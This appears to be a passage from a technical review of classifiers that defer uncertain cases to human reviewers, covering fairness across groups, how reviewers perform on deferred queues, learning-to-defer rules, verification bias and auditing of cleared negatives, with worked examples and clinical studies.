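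Jones and colleagues compared these results with an imaginary system that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spreads them across groups at random. The real classifiers did worse than this system on the worst group. They then trained classifiers to minimize the loss of the worst-off group, which made accuracy more equal across groups before any deferral. Deferral then improved accuracy in every group. The method requires a group label for each training case, which developers often don't have.

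Deferral can disadvantage people even when the classifier is accurate on the cases it accepts. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a lender that uses a model for most loan applications and sends uncertain ones to its staff. Applicants from groups with thin or unreliable credit histories will tend to get uncertain predictions. They then wait longer, and their result depends more on which loan officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a seemingly neutral threshold could therefore be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They think it would be legally safer to show staff every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, but they do not know whether this would lead to better decisions.

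A difference in deferral rates does not always mean that a model serves one group badly. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how school students will answer mathematics questions. At 80% coverage, the models deferred 19–22% of predictions for each gender category. Deferral rates varied more by age, from 15–18% for students in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29% for those in Years 9 to 11. The study attributes this to older students getting harder questions, which is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing age groups on equally difficult questions.

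*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes existing deferral methods for checking fairness only across a few large groups, which can miss effects on the small subgroups that confidence-based deferral particularly affects. It also cites, in favor of deferral, Schreuder and Chzhen's result that a classifier forced to decide every case cannot always meet some fairness criteria, such as equal error rates across groups.

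The system in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) uses deferral to target unfair predictions directly. It checks whether a person belongs to a subgroup that the classifier seems to treat unfavorably, and whether similar people from a favored group got better results. If a prediction looks unfair but the classifier is confident, the system sends it to a human reviewer with an explanation. If the prediction looks unfair and the classifier is uncertain, the system reverses it without review. This narrows the differences between groups among accepted cases and saves reviewers' time, but some people get a decision that neither the original classifier nor a human made.

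### Remedies and their costs

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method that sets separate limits on the deferral rates for positives and negatives. A case's true class is unknown at the time of deferral, so in practice the designer adjusts the two score cut-offs and checks the resulting rates on labeled cases.

Lowering the upper cut-off turns some deferred positives into alarms but also causes more false alarms. Raising the lower cut-off shortens the queue, but the classifier then clears more positives. To reach 90% coverage among positives in the running example, the classifier would have to accept 60 of the 80 deferred positives. If its error rate on these 60 were the same as on all 80, it would miss about 26 of them, in addition to the 6 positives it already misses. The designer could also equalize coverage by deferring more negatives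 until coverage was 60% for both classes, but this would increase the queue from 1,000 cases to 4,000 without adding any positives.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, derive the best rule for reducing balanced error, which is the average of each class's error rate among accepted cases. With two classes, the rule uses a separate constant threshold for each. A single confidence threshold is not optimal, even for a classifier trained to weight both classes equally. The thresholds are hard to find because each class's weight depends on how many of its cases the rule accepts, which in turn depends on the thresholds.

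Like any error rate among accepted cases, balanced error can be low because a rule accepts only a few easy positives. The derivation has to assume that the best rule accepts at least some minimum number from each class. A designer who wants the classifier to decide a reasonable share of positives would need to add that as a separate requirement. (Conformal methods can offer guarantees for each class, though these concern how often a set of possible labels includes the true one, not how many cases the system accepts.)

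Another approach, from *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2023), is to choose which cases to defer by their effect on AUC. AUC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative, so a positive that outscores fewer negatives than average lowers it, as does a negative outscored by fewer positives than average. Deferring either kind raises AUC among the remaining cases. The paper's method, AUCross, estimates the range of scores in which both kinds occur and puts the deferred band in the middle of that range instead of around 0.5. A variant, PlugInAUC, does the same using a separate validation set. These were the two methods in the later benchmark whose minority coefficients stayed near 1.

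One test used data on 37,500 borrowers, 6.7% of whom got into financial distress. The table compares AUCross with an ordinary confidence rule at a target coverage of 75%. Coverage among positives, the number of errors and the last row are calculated from the published figures.

| Measure | Confidence rule | AUCross |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall coverage | 75.6% | 74.8% |
| Coverage among positives | 24% | 75% |
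| Positives among accepted cases | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| AUC among accepted cases | 0.738 | 0.904 |
| Accuracy among accepted cases | 98.0% | 93.9% |
| Errors among accepted cases | about 570 | about 1,700 |
| Accuracy if every accepted case were called negative | 97.9% | 93.3% |

AUCross keeps positives and negatives in their original proportions and ranks them much better, but it makes three times as many errors on the cases it accepts. This trade-off may suit a lender that uses the scores to rank applicants and picks its own cut-off, but it would suit a hospital less well if the classifier's yes-or-no answers were final. AUCross also trains the classifier several times, which takes a lot of compute for large image models, so Pugnana and Ruggieri recommend PlugInAUC for images.

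The confidence rule's 98.0% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the rule had deferred most of the positives. At 99% coverage it was 94.2% accurate, so its error rate on accepted cases fell by about two-thirds as it deferred more. A program that called every accepted case negative would have improved about as much, from 93.7% to 97.9%.

Reporting results separately for each class makes problems like this visible, though it does not change which cases the system defers. Coverage among positives is not enough. In the bell-curve example at 0.1% prevalence, the system accepts 91% of positives but classifies nearly all of those as negative. A report therefore needs to give the shares of positives found, missed and deferred, and of negatives cleared, falsely flagged and deferred.

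The main difficulty is confirming the true class of enough cases, including those the classifier cleared. Rare positives also make the estimates imprecise. Even with 265 cancers, Nazarov and colleagues could only estimate that the gap in coverage was between about 6 and 16 percentage points.

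## How reviewers perform on deferred cases

The classifier in the running example defers 80 of the 200 positives, so the number of positives the whole system finds depends heavily on how many of those 80 the reviewer recognizes.

### System sensitivity and the break-even miss rate

System sensitivity combines the classifier's finds with the reviewer's:

system sensitivity = (accepted positives found + deferred positives the reviewer finds) / all positives.

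Of the 200 positives, the classifier accepts 120 and defers 80. It finds 114 of the positives it accepts and labels the other 6 negative. A reviewer who misses 25% of the deferred positives finds 60 and misses 20. The system therefore finds 174 of the 200 positives, a sensitivity of 87%, and misses 26.

| Reviewer's miss rate on deferred positives | Positives missed in all | System sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|
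| 0% | 6 | 97% |
| 10% | 14 | 93% |
| 25% | 26 | 87% |
| 42.5% | 40 | 80% |
| 60% | 54 | 73% |

Deferral increases the number of missed positives if the reviewer misses more than 42.5% of the deferred positives (34 of 80), which is the classifier's own miss rate on them. An evaluator who has the classifier's forced answers on the deferred cases can calculate this break-even rate before anyone reviews a case.

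The classifier would have raised false alarms on 312 of the 920 deferred negatives, so a reviewer has to raise them on fewer than 34% to do better. Break-evens for both sensitivity and false alarms are necessary, because a reviewer could reach a system sensitivity of 97% by calling every deferred case positive.

The same counts also give the number of reviews needed for each extra positive. In 1,000 reviews, a reviewer who misses 25% of deferred positives catches 14 more positives than the classifier alone would, or one for about every 71 reviews. With a miss rate of 10%, the reviewer catches one more for about every 38 reviews.

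### Why a reviewer's average accuracy is the wrong input

This formula should use the reviewer's miss rate on deferred positives, which may be higher than their usual rate because deferred cases may be hard for people too. Suppose a reviewer who read all 10,000 cases would miss 30 of the 200 positives, or 15%. At that rate, the reviewer would miss 12 of the 80 deferred positives, and the classifier's 6 misses among accepted cases would bring the total to 18. But if the reviewer struggles with the same cases as the classifier, 26 of the 30 misses might be among the deferred positives. The system would then miss 32 positives, 2 more than the reviewer would miss working alone.

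The average can also understate how much a reviewer helps. A reviewer who misses 30% of every kind of positive is worse overall than the classifier, which misses 20%. This reviewer would still cut total misses from 40 to 30, because the classifier would miss far more than 30% of the positives it defers.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured how much the cases that are difficult for people overlap with those that are difficult for a model. Their model classified photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti by whether they contained an animal, and it deferred about 1% of them. On the photographs used to tune the system, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. The researchers recruited 198 other people online and gave each 80 deferred photographs. When shown no message about the model, these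 people were right 58.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The two groups were different, and the online participants had only brief training, so difficulty may not explain the whole drop. The researchers also picked the 80 photographs so that the model was right on half of them, whereas it was right on 57.7% of all the cases it deferred, but this made little difference to the participants' accuracy. When participants did not see the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. In a queue with the real mix, they would be right about 60% of the time, about 2 points better than the model's forced answers.

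### The usual simulation and its assumption

Most evaluations of deferral with human reviewers are simulations. The evaluator takes cases that people and the classifier have already labeled separately and applies the referral threshold. The evaluator then keeps the classifier's answers on accepted cases, uses people's recorded answers on deferred cases, and compares all the answers with the truth. This lets the evaluator try every threshold without asking anyone to read a case again. It also uses people's answers on the deferred cases themselves, which avoids the error of relying on their average performance.

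But the people who gave those answers may have had less information than a real reviewer would. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, point out that physicians use information a model never receives, such as what the patient tells them. A person labeling archived scans would not have this information either. The people who gave the recorded answers also did not know that a model had deferred the case. The simulation assumes that knowing this would not have changed their answers.

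### A test of the assumption with 259 clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states, after registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The clinicians chose treatments for patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient can have any combination of them, so each case required separate yes-or-no decisions on antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. The 45 cases came from real patients, and at least four physicians had reviewed each record to establish the true diagnoses.

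Each clinician treated three patients with no AI and then six with a model that scored the likelihood of each condition. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. For the other 134, they withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". They chose the 28 by checking the predictions against the true diagnoses, so about nine in ten of those withheld were wrong. These clinicians could continue only after confirming that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe" that the patient had the condition.

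The table gives results, with 95% intervals, for the decisions those 28 predictions covered. A false negative here means failing to treat a condition the patient had.

| Measure | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Same predictions withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| False negative rate | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| False positive rate | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

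Withholding the model's wrong predictions eliminated the extra false alarms but not the extra misses. Clinicians who were told that the model had deferred left as many conditions untreated as those who saw its wrong predictions, and significantly more than clinicians with no AI. Their accuracy was not significantly lower than with no AI, so evaluators who reported only accuracy could have concluded that the assumption held.

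A difference of this size would wipe out the benefit of deferral in the running example. A simulation based on unaided reviewers, with a miss rate of 31%, would predict about 31 missed positives in all. With a miss rate of 42%, the system would miss about 40, the same as with no deferral. (The two tasks are very different, so this shows only how much the assumption can matter.)

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that a deferral did not mean this. Or the visible predictions for the patient's other conditions may have drawn their attention away from the deferred one. If the second explanation is right, the effect might be smaller for a classifier that looks for a single condition, because a deferral would leave no other predictions on the screen. Clinicians also rated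 cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17).

Misses increased mostly among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice. Their false negative rate rose from 30% with no AI to 43% with deferral, while the rate among the 78 clinicians with experience rose from 35% to 37%. Clinicians may learn with experience what a deferral means, but the researchers did not test the difference between the groups for statistical significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians. The rise was similar across training levels, at 11 percentage points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

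The experiment is also limited because it was an online survey about written cases, with no patient at risk. All clinicians did the no-AI cases first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the change from that baseline, but this does not affect the comparison between the two AI groups. The registered primary outcome was diagnostic accuracy, while the figures above are for treatment, although Jabbour and colleagues report similar trends for both.

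The experiment used the true diagnosis to choose which cases to defer, so the quality of the referral rule did not affect the results. No real system can choose cases this way, and a rule based on confidence withholds many correct answers, 654 out of 1,000 in the running example. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the harm of showing reviewers the classifier's answer.

### What to tell reviewers

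Bondi and colleagues' experiment compared four messages. Each participant saw 20 of the deferred photographs with each message, and no one knew that the model had deferred all of them. The table gives the share of correct answers, and the figures in the right-hand column were calculated from published averages.

| Message about deferral | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---:|---:|
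| None | 58.4% | about 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

The deferral message improved people's accuracy, but showing them the model's answer reduced it. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the model had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it had classified incorrectly. Bondi and colleagues think the gain was smaller than the loss because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so seeing its answer could change fewer of their judgments. People followed the model more when they were unsure of their own judgment.

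If those two effects stayed the same in other queues, showing reviewers the model's answer would improve their overall accuracy when the model was right on more than about 63% of deferred cases. The classifier in the running example would be right on 65% of all its deferred cases but on only 57.5% of the deferred positives. Showing its answers might therefore make reviewers more accurate overall but cause them to miss more positives.

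The deferral message improved accuracy here but led to more misses among Jabbour's clinicians. The two results do not directly conflict. Bondi and colleagues measured accuracy, which combines missed animals with false alarms, and their experiment had no true no-AI baseline because all participants knew they were working with a model. They suspect that the message made people concentrate harder, but they did not record how long people took. They also doubt that their results will hold for other tasks or for experts. Both experiments show that the wording on the reviewer's screen affects how reviewers perform, so a test that leaves it out evaluates a different system.

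When a model only advises and a person makes every decision, deferral may also change how people use the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI that either always advised or sometimes abstained. The abstentions were random, so the advice was equally good in both groups. When the AI sometimes abstained, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice, while people who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less. An evaluation of such a system needs to include the cases with advice as well as the deferred ones.

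### Rare targets and lopsided queues

Reviewers also tend to miss a larger share of positives when positives are rare in the queue, which is called the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts the original laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time. The effect comes mostly from people requiring more evidence before they say "yes" when targets are rare, not from seeing less well, so false alarms tend to fall as misses rise.

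Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these added, about 1% of cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in the clinic. In the laboratory, the radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers, but that seems unlikely to explain why they missed fewer cancers.

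*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports a similar gap on 758 mammograms, half with cancer. Radiologists flagged 64% of the cancers in the original screening and 84% in a reader study without AI, while specificity fell from 96% to 67%.

A reader study with a balanced set of cases can therefore make deferral look better than it is. The system in the running example would miss about 16 positives at the laboratory miss rate of 12%, but 30 at the clinic's rate of 30%.

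Positives are more common in the example's deferred queue than in the ordinary workload, so the prevalence effect would predict fewer misses in the queue. Pesenti and colleagues showed in experiments on training data how unbalanced such queues can become. They also tested how an unbalanced queue affects people, and their result suggests the opposite of that prediction.

In the study, 226 people each sorted 150 photographs of galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. They were told that an AI model had deferred these images to a person. One group got 75 of each kind, another got 135 smooth galaxies and 15 non-smooth ones, and a third got the reverse. Nobody received feedback. The two figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published averages.

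| Queue | Correct on smooth galaxies | Correct on non-smooth galaxies | Correct overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half and half | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class dominated their queue and better on the rare one, the opposite of what the prevalence effect predicts. The simple average of the two class accuracies is 72% to 75% in every row, so people in the lopsided groups were about as good at telling the two classes apart as the others. Their overall accuracy fell because their mistakes shifted to the common class. In the queue that was 90% smooth, they called only about 57% of the galaxies smooth, as though they expected a more even mix.

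Pesenti and colleagues think this may be a "test-taker's effect", named after students who doubt a run of identical correct answers on a multiple-choice exam and change one. As evidence, they report that people in the lopsided queues were more often wrong when they switched answers after a longer run. They call this analysis exploratory, and the evidence is weak because the same pattern could appear even if people judged every image independently. In a lopsided queue, long runs are more often of the majority answer, and switching away from that answer is usually a mistake.

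The lack of feedback could also explain the errors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people sorted ambiguous items without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened their idea of it to include more borderline items. Someone who keeps answering "no" without learning whether they were right cannot tell whether targets are rare or their own standard is too strict. This uncertainty would produce the same errors as the test-taker's effect, and the galaxy study doesn't show which was responsible. Accuracy in that study stayed level across the 150 images, so whatever caused the errors set in early.

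In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) varied whether participants received feedback. Novices and medical professionals judged whether images of white blood cells showed a type that can indicate leukemia. When these cells became rarer, both groups demanded more evidence before identifying one if they received feedback, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, there was little or no shift. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports the same pattern in a large online study of skin lesions, and adds that people who had seen rare targets with feedback stayed cautious in the next block. A reviewer who moves from ordinary screening to the deferred queue might likewise continue to apply a strict standard.

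Evans's radiologists got no immediate feedback either, but they knew from experience that cancer is rare in screening. Lyu and colleagues suggest that such knowledge can have the same effect as feedback. This complicates Pesenti and colleagues' proposal to warn reviewers that the queue may be lopsided. The warning could prevent misses if positives dominate the queue, but if positives are 8% of it, as in the running example, a reviewer who learns this might start to miss more of them. The safest test uses a queue with the expected share of positives and gives reviewers the same instructions and feedback they will have at work.

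### Referral rules that learn from reviewers' errors

An ordinary referral threshold takes no account of the reviewer. Learning to defer is a family of methods that train the referral rule on reviewers' past answers as well as on the true labels. For a fixed classifier, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the best rule, which is to defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the reviewer's by at least the cost of asking. If every error counts as 1, the rule is to defer when

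chance the reviewer is right − chance the classifier is right ≥ cost of a review.

A confidence threshold of 0.9 always defers the case with a score of 0.30, even though "negative" is 70% likely to be right. If there is no penalty for reviews, learning to defer sends the case to a reviewer who is right 80% of the time on similar cases, but not to one who is right 65% of the time. If a review is penalized 0.15 times as much as an error, learning to defer sends the case to neither reviewer.

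An evaluator still needs system sensitivity and system specificity separately, even though system accuracy is then the natural score. A deferral rule can raise accuracy by sending reviewers cases in which they correct false alarms, without deferring the positives that the classifier missed.

These methods also build into the referral rule the assumption that Jabbour and colleagues tested. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis assumes training examples with observed reviewer answers, reviewers whose behavior does not change, and no limit on their availability. But a new referral rule changes the mix of cases in the queue, and the galaxy study suggests that the mix changes how reviewers answer. Their earlier answers may not predict their answers under the new rule, so the final test has to use new answers from reviewers working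 with the trained rule.

### Capacity, delay and reviewers who change

The system sensitivity formula counts a deferred positive as found only if someone reviews it. Suppose the reviewers in the example miss 10% of the positives they see but have time for only 600 of the 1,000 deferred cases, picked at random. They see about 48 of the 80 deferred positives and miss 5. If nobody reviews the other 32, the system misses about 43 positives in total, including those among accepted cases, compared with 40 if it deferred nothing. These reviewers need to read at least 64% of the queue for the system to miss no more positives than it would without deferral. Using the classifier's forced answer for unread cases would catch more than half of the 32 and reduce the total to about 24 misses.

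Reading order also matters, because reviewers who start with the highest scores will read the 46 deferred positives that the classifier would have called positive before they reach the 34 would-be false negatives. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* raises the same concern about software that moves suspicious brain scans to the front of a radiologist's list, since any abnormality the software misses goes to the back. The two studies the review found on such software did not establish how long those patients waited or whether the wait harmed them. An evaluation should therefore report the time to a decision for deferred positives separately from the average for the whole queue.

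Reviewers' accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper proposes a referral rule that tracks the reviewer's recent record and defers less as that record worsens. In image-sorting tests with simulated reviewers, the rule raised system accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points over a rule that ignored time. Most of the gain came from learning the reviewer's typical daily pattern in advance, and live feedback mattered more when the reviewer departed from that pattern.

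However, live feedback shows whether the reviewer was right only on deferred cases, and only after someone has confirmed the true answer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies deferral to overloaded experts, likewise has to estimate accuracy from feedback that arrives late and covers only some cases. If a rule stops deferring to a tired reviewer, there is no new feedback to show that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional extra case to check.

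## Finding missed positives when most cases have no confirmed label

The tables in the running example give the true class of all 10,000 cases. A hospital using the same system would know the true class of far fewer. Doctors follow up the 292 alarms with a biopsy or another test, and reviewers look at the 1,000 deferred cases. The 8,708 people with an accepted "negative" go home without further testing. If 6 of them have the condition, the hospital may not find out until symptoms appear months later, if at all.

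### How unchecked negatives raise sensitivity

Partial verification means that only some cases get the reference test, which establishes the true class. It biases the results if the classifier's answer affects which cases get that test. de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain why partial verification is often unavoidable. When a scan is used to look for cancer that has spread, for example, surgeons can biopsy only the spots it picks out.

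If nobody discovers a missed positive, the total number of positives excludes it but the number found stays the same, so measured sensitivity is too high. The table shows this for the running example, with a reviewer who misses 8 of the 80 deferred positives.

| Cases with a confirmed class | Known positives | Known misses | Apparent system sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 186 / 200 = 93% |
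| Alarms and all deferred cases | 194 | 8 | 186 / 194 = 96% |
| Alarms and deferred cases the reviewer calls positive | 186 | 0 | 186 / 186 = 100% |

The 6 accepted false negatives are missing from the second row, so the classifier's sensitivity on accepted cases appears to be 100% instead of 95%. The third row is probably closest to ordinary practice, but its 100% is meaningless because a classifier that wrongly cleared 100 of the 120 positives it accepts would also score 100%.

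The specificity estimate, by contrast, is too low because correctly cleared cases also go unchecked. In the second and third rows, the only accepted cases confirmed to be negative are the 178 false alarms, so the classifier's specificity on accepted cases appears to be zero.

An evaluator can correct for this if at least some cleared cases were checked. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy anyway and 5 have cancer. Among people with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, assumes that cancer is as common among the unchecked people as among the checked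 people with the same scan result:

- Cancers with an abnormal scan: 50/75 × 100 = 67
- Cancers with a normal scan: 5/40 × 400 = 50
- Corrected sensitivity: 67 / (67 + 50) = 57%

The correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%, which reverses the conclusion about the scan. The same method works for tests with a third possible result. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (2022) applies it to a breast test whose results are positive, suspect or negative, and scales up the suspect results separately. An evaluator could treat deferred cases the same way.

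The assumption may be wrong, however. Doctors who order a biopsy after a normal scan may have felt a lump or know of a family history. Cancer would then be more common among the 40 than among the other 360, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. de Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which uses everything recorded about each patient to fill in several plausible diagnoses. But if doctors acted on something they did not record, no one can detect this from the data.

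A screening program in Uganda avoided much of this difficulty by choosing at random which negatives to check. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses with handheld ultrasound devices screened schoolchildren for rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart valves. Every child who screened positive had a full ultrasound, as did 3,301 of the 10,658 who screened negative, chosen at random within age groups. Among the children checked, the nurses had caught 98 confirmed cases and missed 24, a sensitivity of 80.3%. After correction for the unchecked negatives, sensitivity was 60.0%, with a 95% interval of 46.6% to 73.5%.

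Simply scaling up the 24 misses would give about 78 misses and a sensitivity of 56%. The researchers' imputation also accounted for age, sex, weight and school class. The unchecked children were about a year younger on average, which may be why the imputation assigned them fewer cases. Of the 24 missed children, 20 had the earliest stage of the disease and none had advanced disease, which the sensitivity does not show.

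Later diagnoses can fill some of the gap, as when a cancer registry records a tumor that surfaces between two screenings. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and reports that only 7 linked negative screens to a registry. (It also credits 11 of them with linking every screen to a final diagnosis, so the exact number is unclear.)

### Why a reviewer's verdict is a poor reference label

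Every deferred case gets a reviewer's verdict, but using that verdict as the true class gives the reviewer perfect sensitivity by definition. It also distorts any assessment of the classifier's forced answers. In the example, the reviewer misses 8 deferred positives, of which the classifier would have missed 5 and found 3. Scored against the reviewer's verdicts, the 5 shared misses count as correct answers and the other 3 count as false alarms by the classifier.

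The verdict may also depend on the classifier. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, tested a system in Taiwan that looks for dangerous lesions in photographs of the mouth. Three specialists examined all 4,283 usable images. They confirmed 12 of the system's high-risk lesions and found 4 more in images it had not flagged, which they would have missed by checking only the flagged ones. This gives a sensitivity of 75% (95% interval 50.5% to 89.8%).

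But the specialists knew the system's answers when they made their judgments, and the study did not use biopsies to confirm those judgments. If a reassuring answer made the specialists less suspicious, the 75% is too high. Their close agreement does not rule out this shared influence. The study also excluded 533 images, 11.1% of those taken, because of poor quality or failed acquisition, so the results omit any lesion visible only in those images.

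Even a reviewer who never sees the classifier's answer can miss disease that the image doesn't show. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026) reviews 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference label was a person's reading of the same image the AI received. The review also cites research on human cadaver jaws, in which readers of a single film X-ray found 16% of the disease that tissue examination confirmed. An AI that copied those readers exactly would score 100% against their labels while missing 84% of the disease.

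A hospital may have biopsy results for patients the classifier flags, a reviewer's opinion for those it defers, and only an absence of complaints for those it clears. de Groot and colleagues call using different reference tests for different patients differential verification, and advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference test. In their example, a simple physical test for elbow fractures, patients with a positive result had an X-ray. Those with a negative result were supposed to get a follow-up telephone call, and an X-ray only if they reported problems, but 181 of them had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to estimate accuracy against X-rays alone, the share of negative results that were correct fell below the desired 97%.

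### Auditing the accepted negatives

An audit gives the reference test to some cases that would not otherwise get it. Suppose the hospital in the example picks 300 of its 8,708 accepted "negative" answers at random. Each of the 6 missed positives among them has a 3.4% chance of being picked, so the audit finds none of them about 81% of the time.

Finding no positives in a random sample of accepted negatives is only weak evidence that the classifier missed none. If 1% of the accepted negatives were really positive, a sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the share that are really positive is therefore about 1%, or 87 people. With 87 misses, the classifier would have found only 114 of the 201 positives among accepted cases, or 57%.

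Finding one miss is little more informative than finding none. One miss in 300 scales up to 29 among all accepted negatives, which implies a sensitivity of 80% on accepted cases. The estimate can be 0, 29 or 58 misses, but never the true 6. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 6, the hospital would need to check about 3,400 people.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published research. A study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on no known false negatives. One false negative would have reduced it to 70%. Resampling the data to get a confidence interval doesn't help, because every resample will also have no false negatives. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test. The corrected accuracy score was about as precise as one from 100 people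 who all had the reference test.

The hospital can find more misses by checking more of the cases where they are likely. Suppose that 5 of the 6 misses are among the 1,000 accepted negatives with scores closest to the referral threshold, and the other is among the remaining 7,708. The table compares the random audit with one that checks 200 of those 1,000 cases and 100 of the rest.

| | Random audit | Audit weighted toward the threshold |
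|---|---:|---:|
| Checked among the nearest 1,000 | about 34 | 200 |
| Checked among the other 7,708 | about 266 | 100 |
| Chance of finding at least one miss | 19% | 68% |
| Typical error in the estimated number of misses | 13 | 10 |
| 95% upper bound if the audit finds none | 87 | 227 |

The second audit needs reweighting, because its sample no longer resembles the accepted negatives as a whole. Each miss found near the threshold counts as 5 (1,000/200), and each miss found elsewhere counts as 77 (7,708/100). This is called inverse probability weighting, because each weight is 1 divided by the chance of selection. Over many audits, the weighted estimate averages 6. Scaling up the sample as if it were random would give an average of 29. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) describes the general method for cases where the chances of selection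 have to be estimated. In an audit, the hospital knows them exactly because it sets them.

The last row shows the drawback of the second audit, which checks only 100 of the confident negatives, so up to 227 misses among the confident negatives could go undetected. The weighted audit is better for finding misses if they are concentrated near the threshold, while the random audit gives a better guarantee if they are not. Since classifiers can be confidently wrong about rare positives, an audit should always include a reasonable number of confident negatives.

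Deferred cases that the reviewer has cleared are worth auditing separately. The example has at most 928 such cases, including 8 misses, so misses are at least 12 times as common among them as among accepted negatives. Checking 300 of them would find at least one miss about 96% of the time.

### DAIRET and its 15 unchecked patients

Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026) show in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* how much a few missing labels can matter. They evaluated DAIRET, a program that checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It labels each patient "suspected" or "not suspected" and cannot defer. An ophthalmologist who did not know its results graded the same photographs, including those of patients it had labeled "not suspected".

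Of the 1,051 patients analyzed, 25 had referable disease, meaning damage serious enough to need a specialist. DAIRET flagged all 25, so its sensitivity was 100%, but with so few cases, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval was 86.3%.

That interval doesn't account for patients without a confirmed diagnosis. The researchers excluded 33 patients because the ophthalmologist's report was missing or incomplete, and DAIRET had cleared 15 of them. They then recalculated its sensitivity assuming that some of the 15 had referable disease.

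| Referable cases among the 15 | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 86.3–100% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 80.4–99.9% |
| 2 | 92.6% | 75.7–99.1% |
| 3 | 89.3% | 71.8–97.7% |

If all 15 had referable disease, sensitivity would be 62.5%. That is very unlikely, since only 2.4% of the analyzed patients had it. One or two cases are more plausible, because the ophthalmologist noted retinopathy in two of the 15 without recording its severity.

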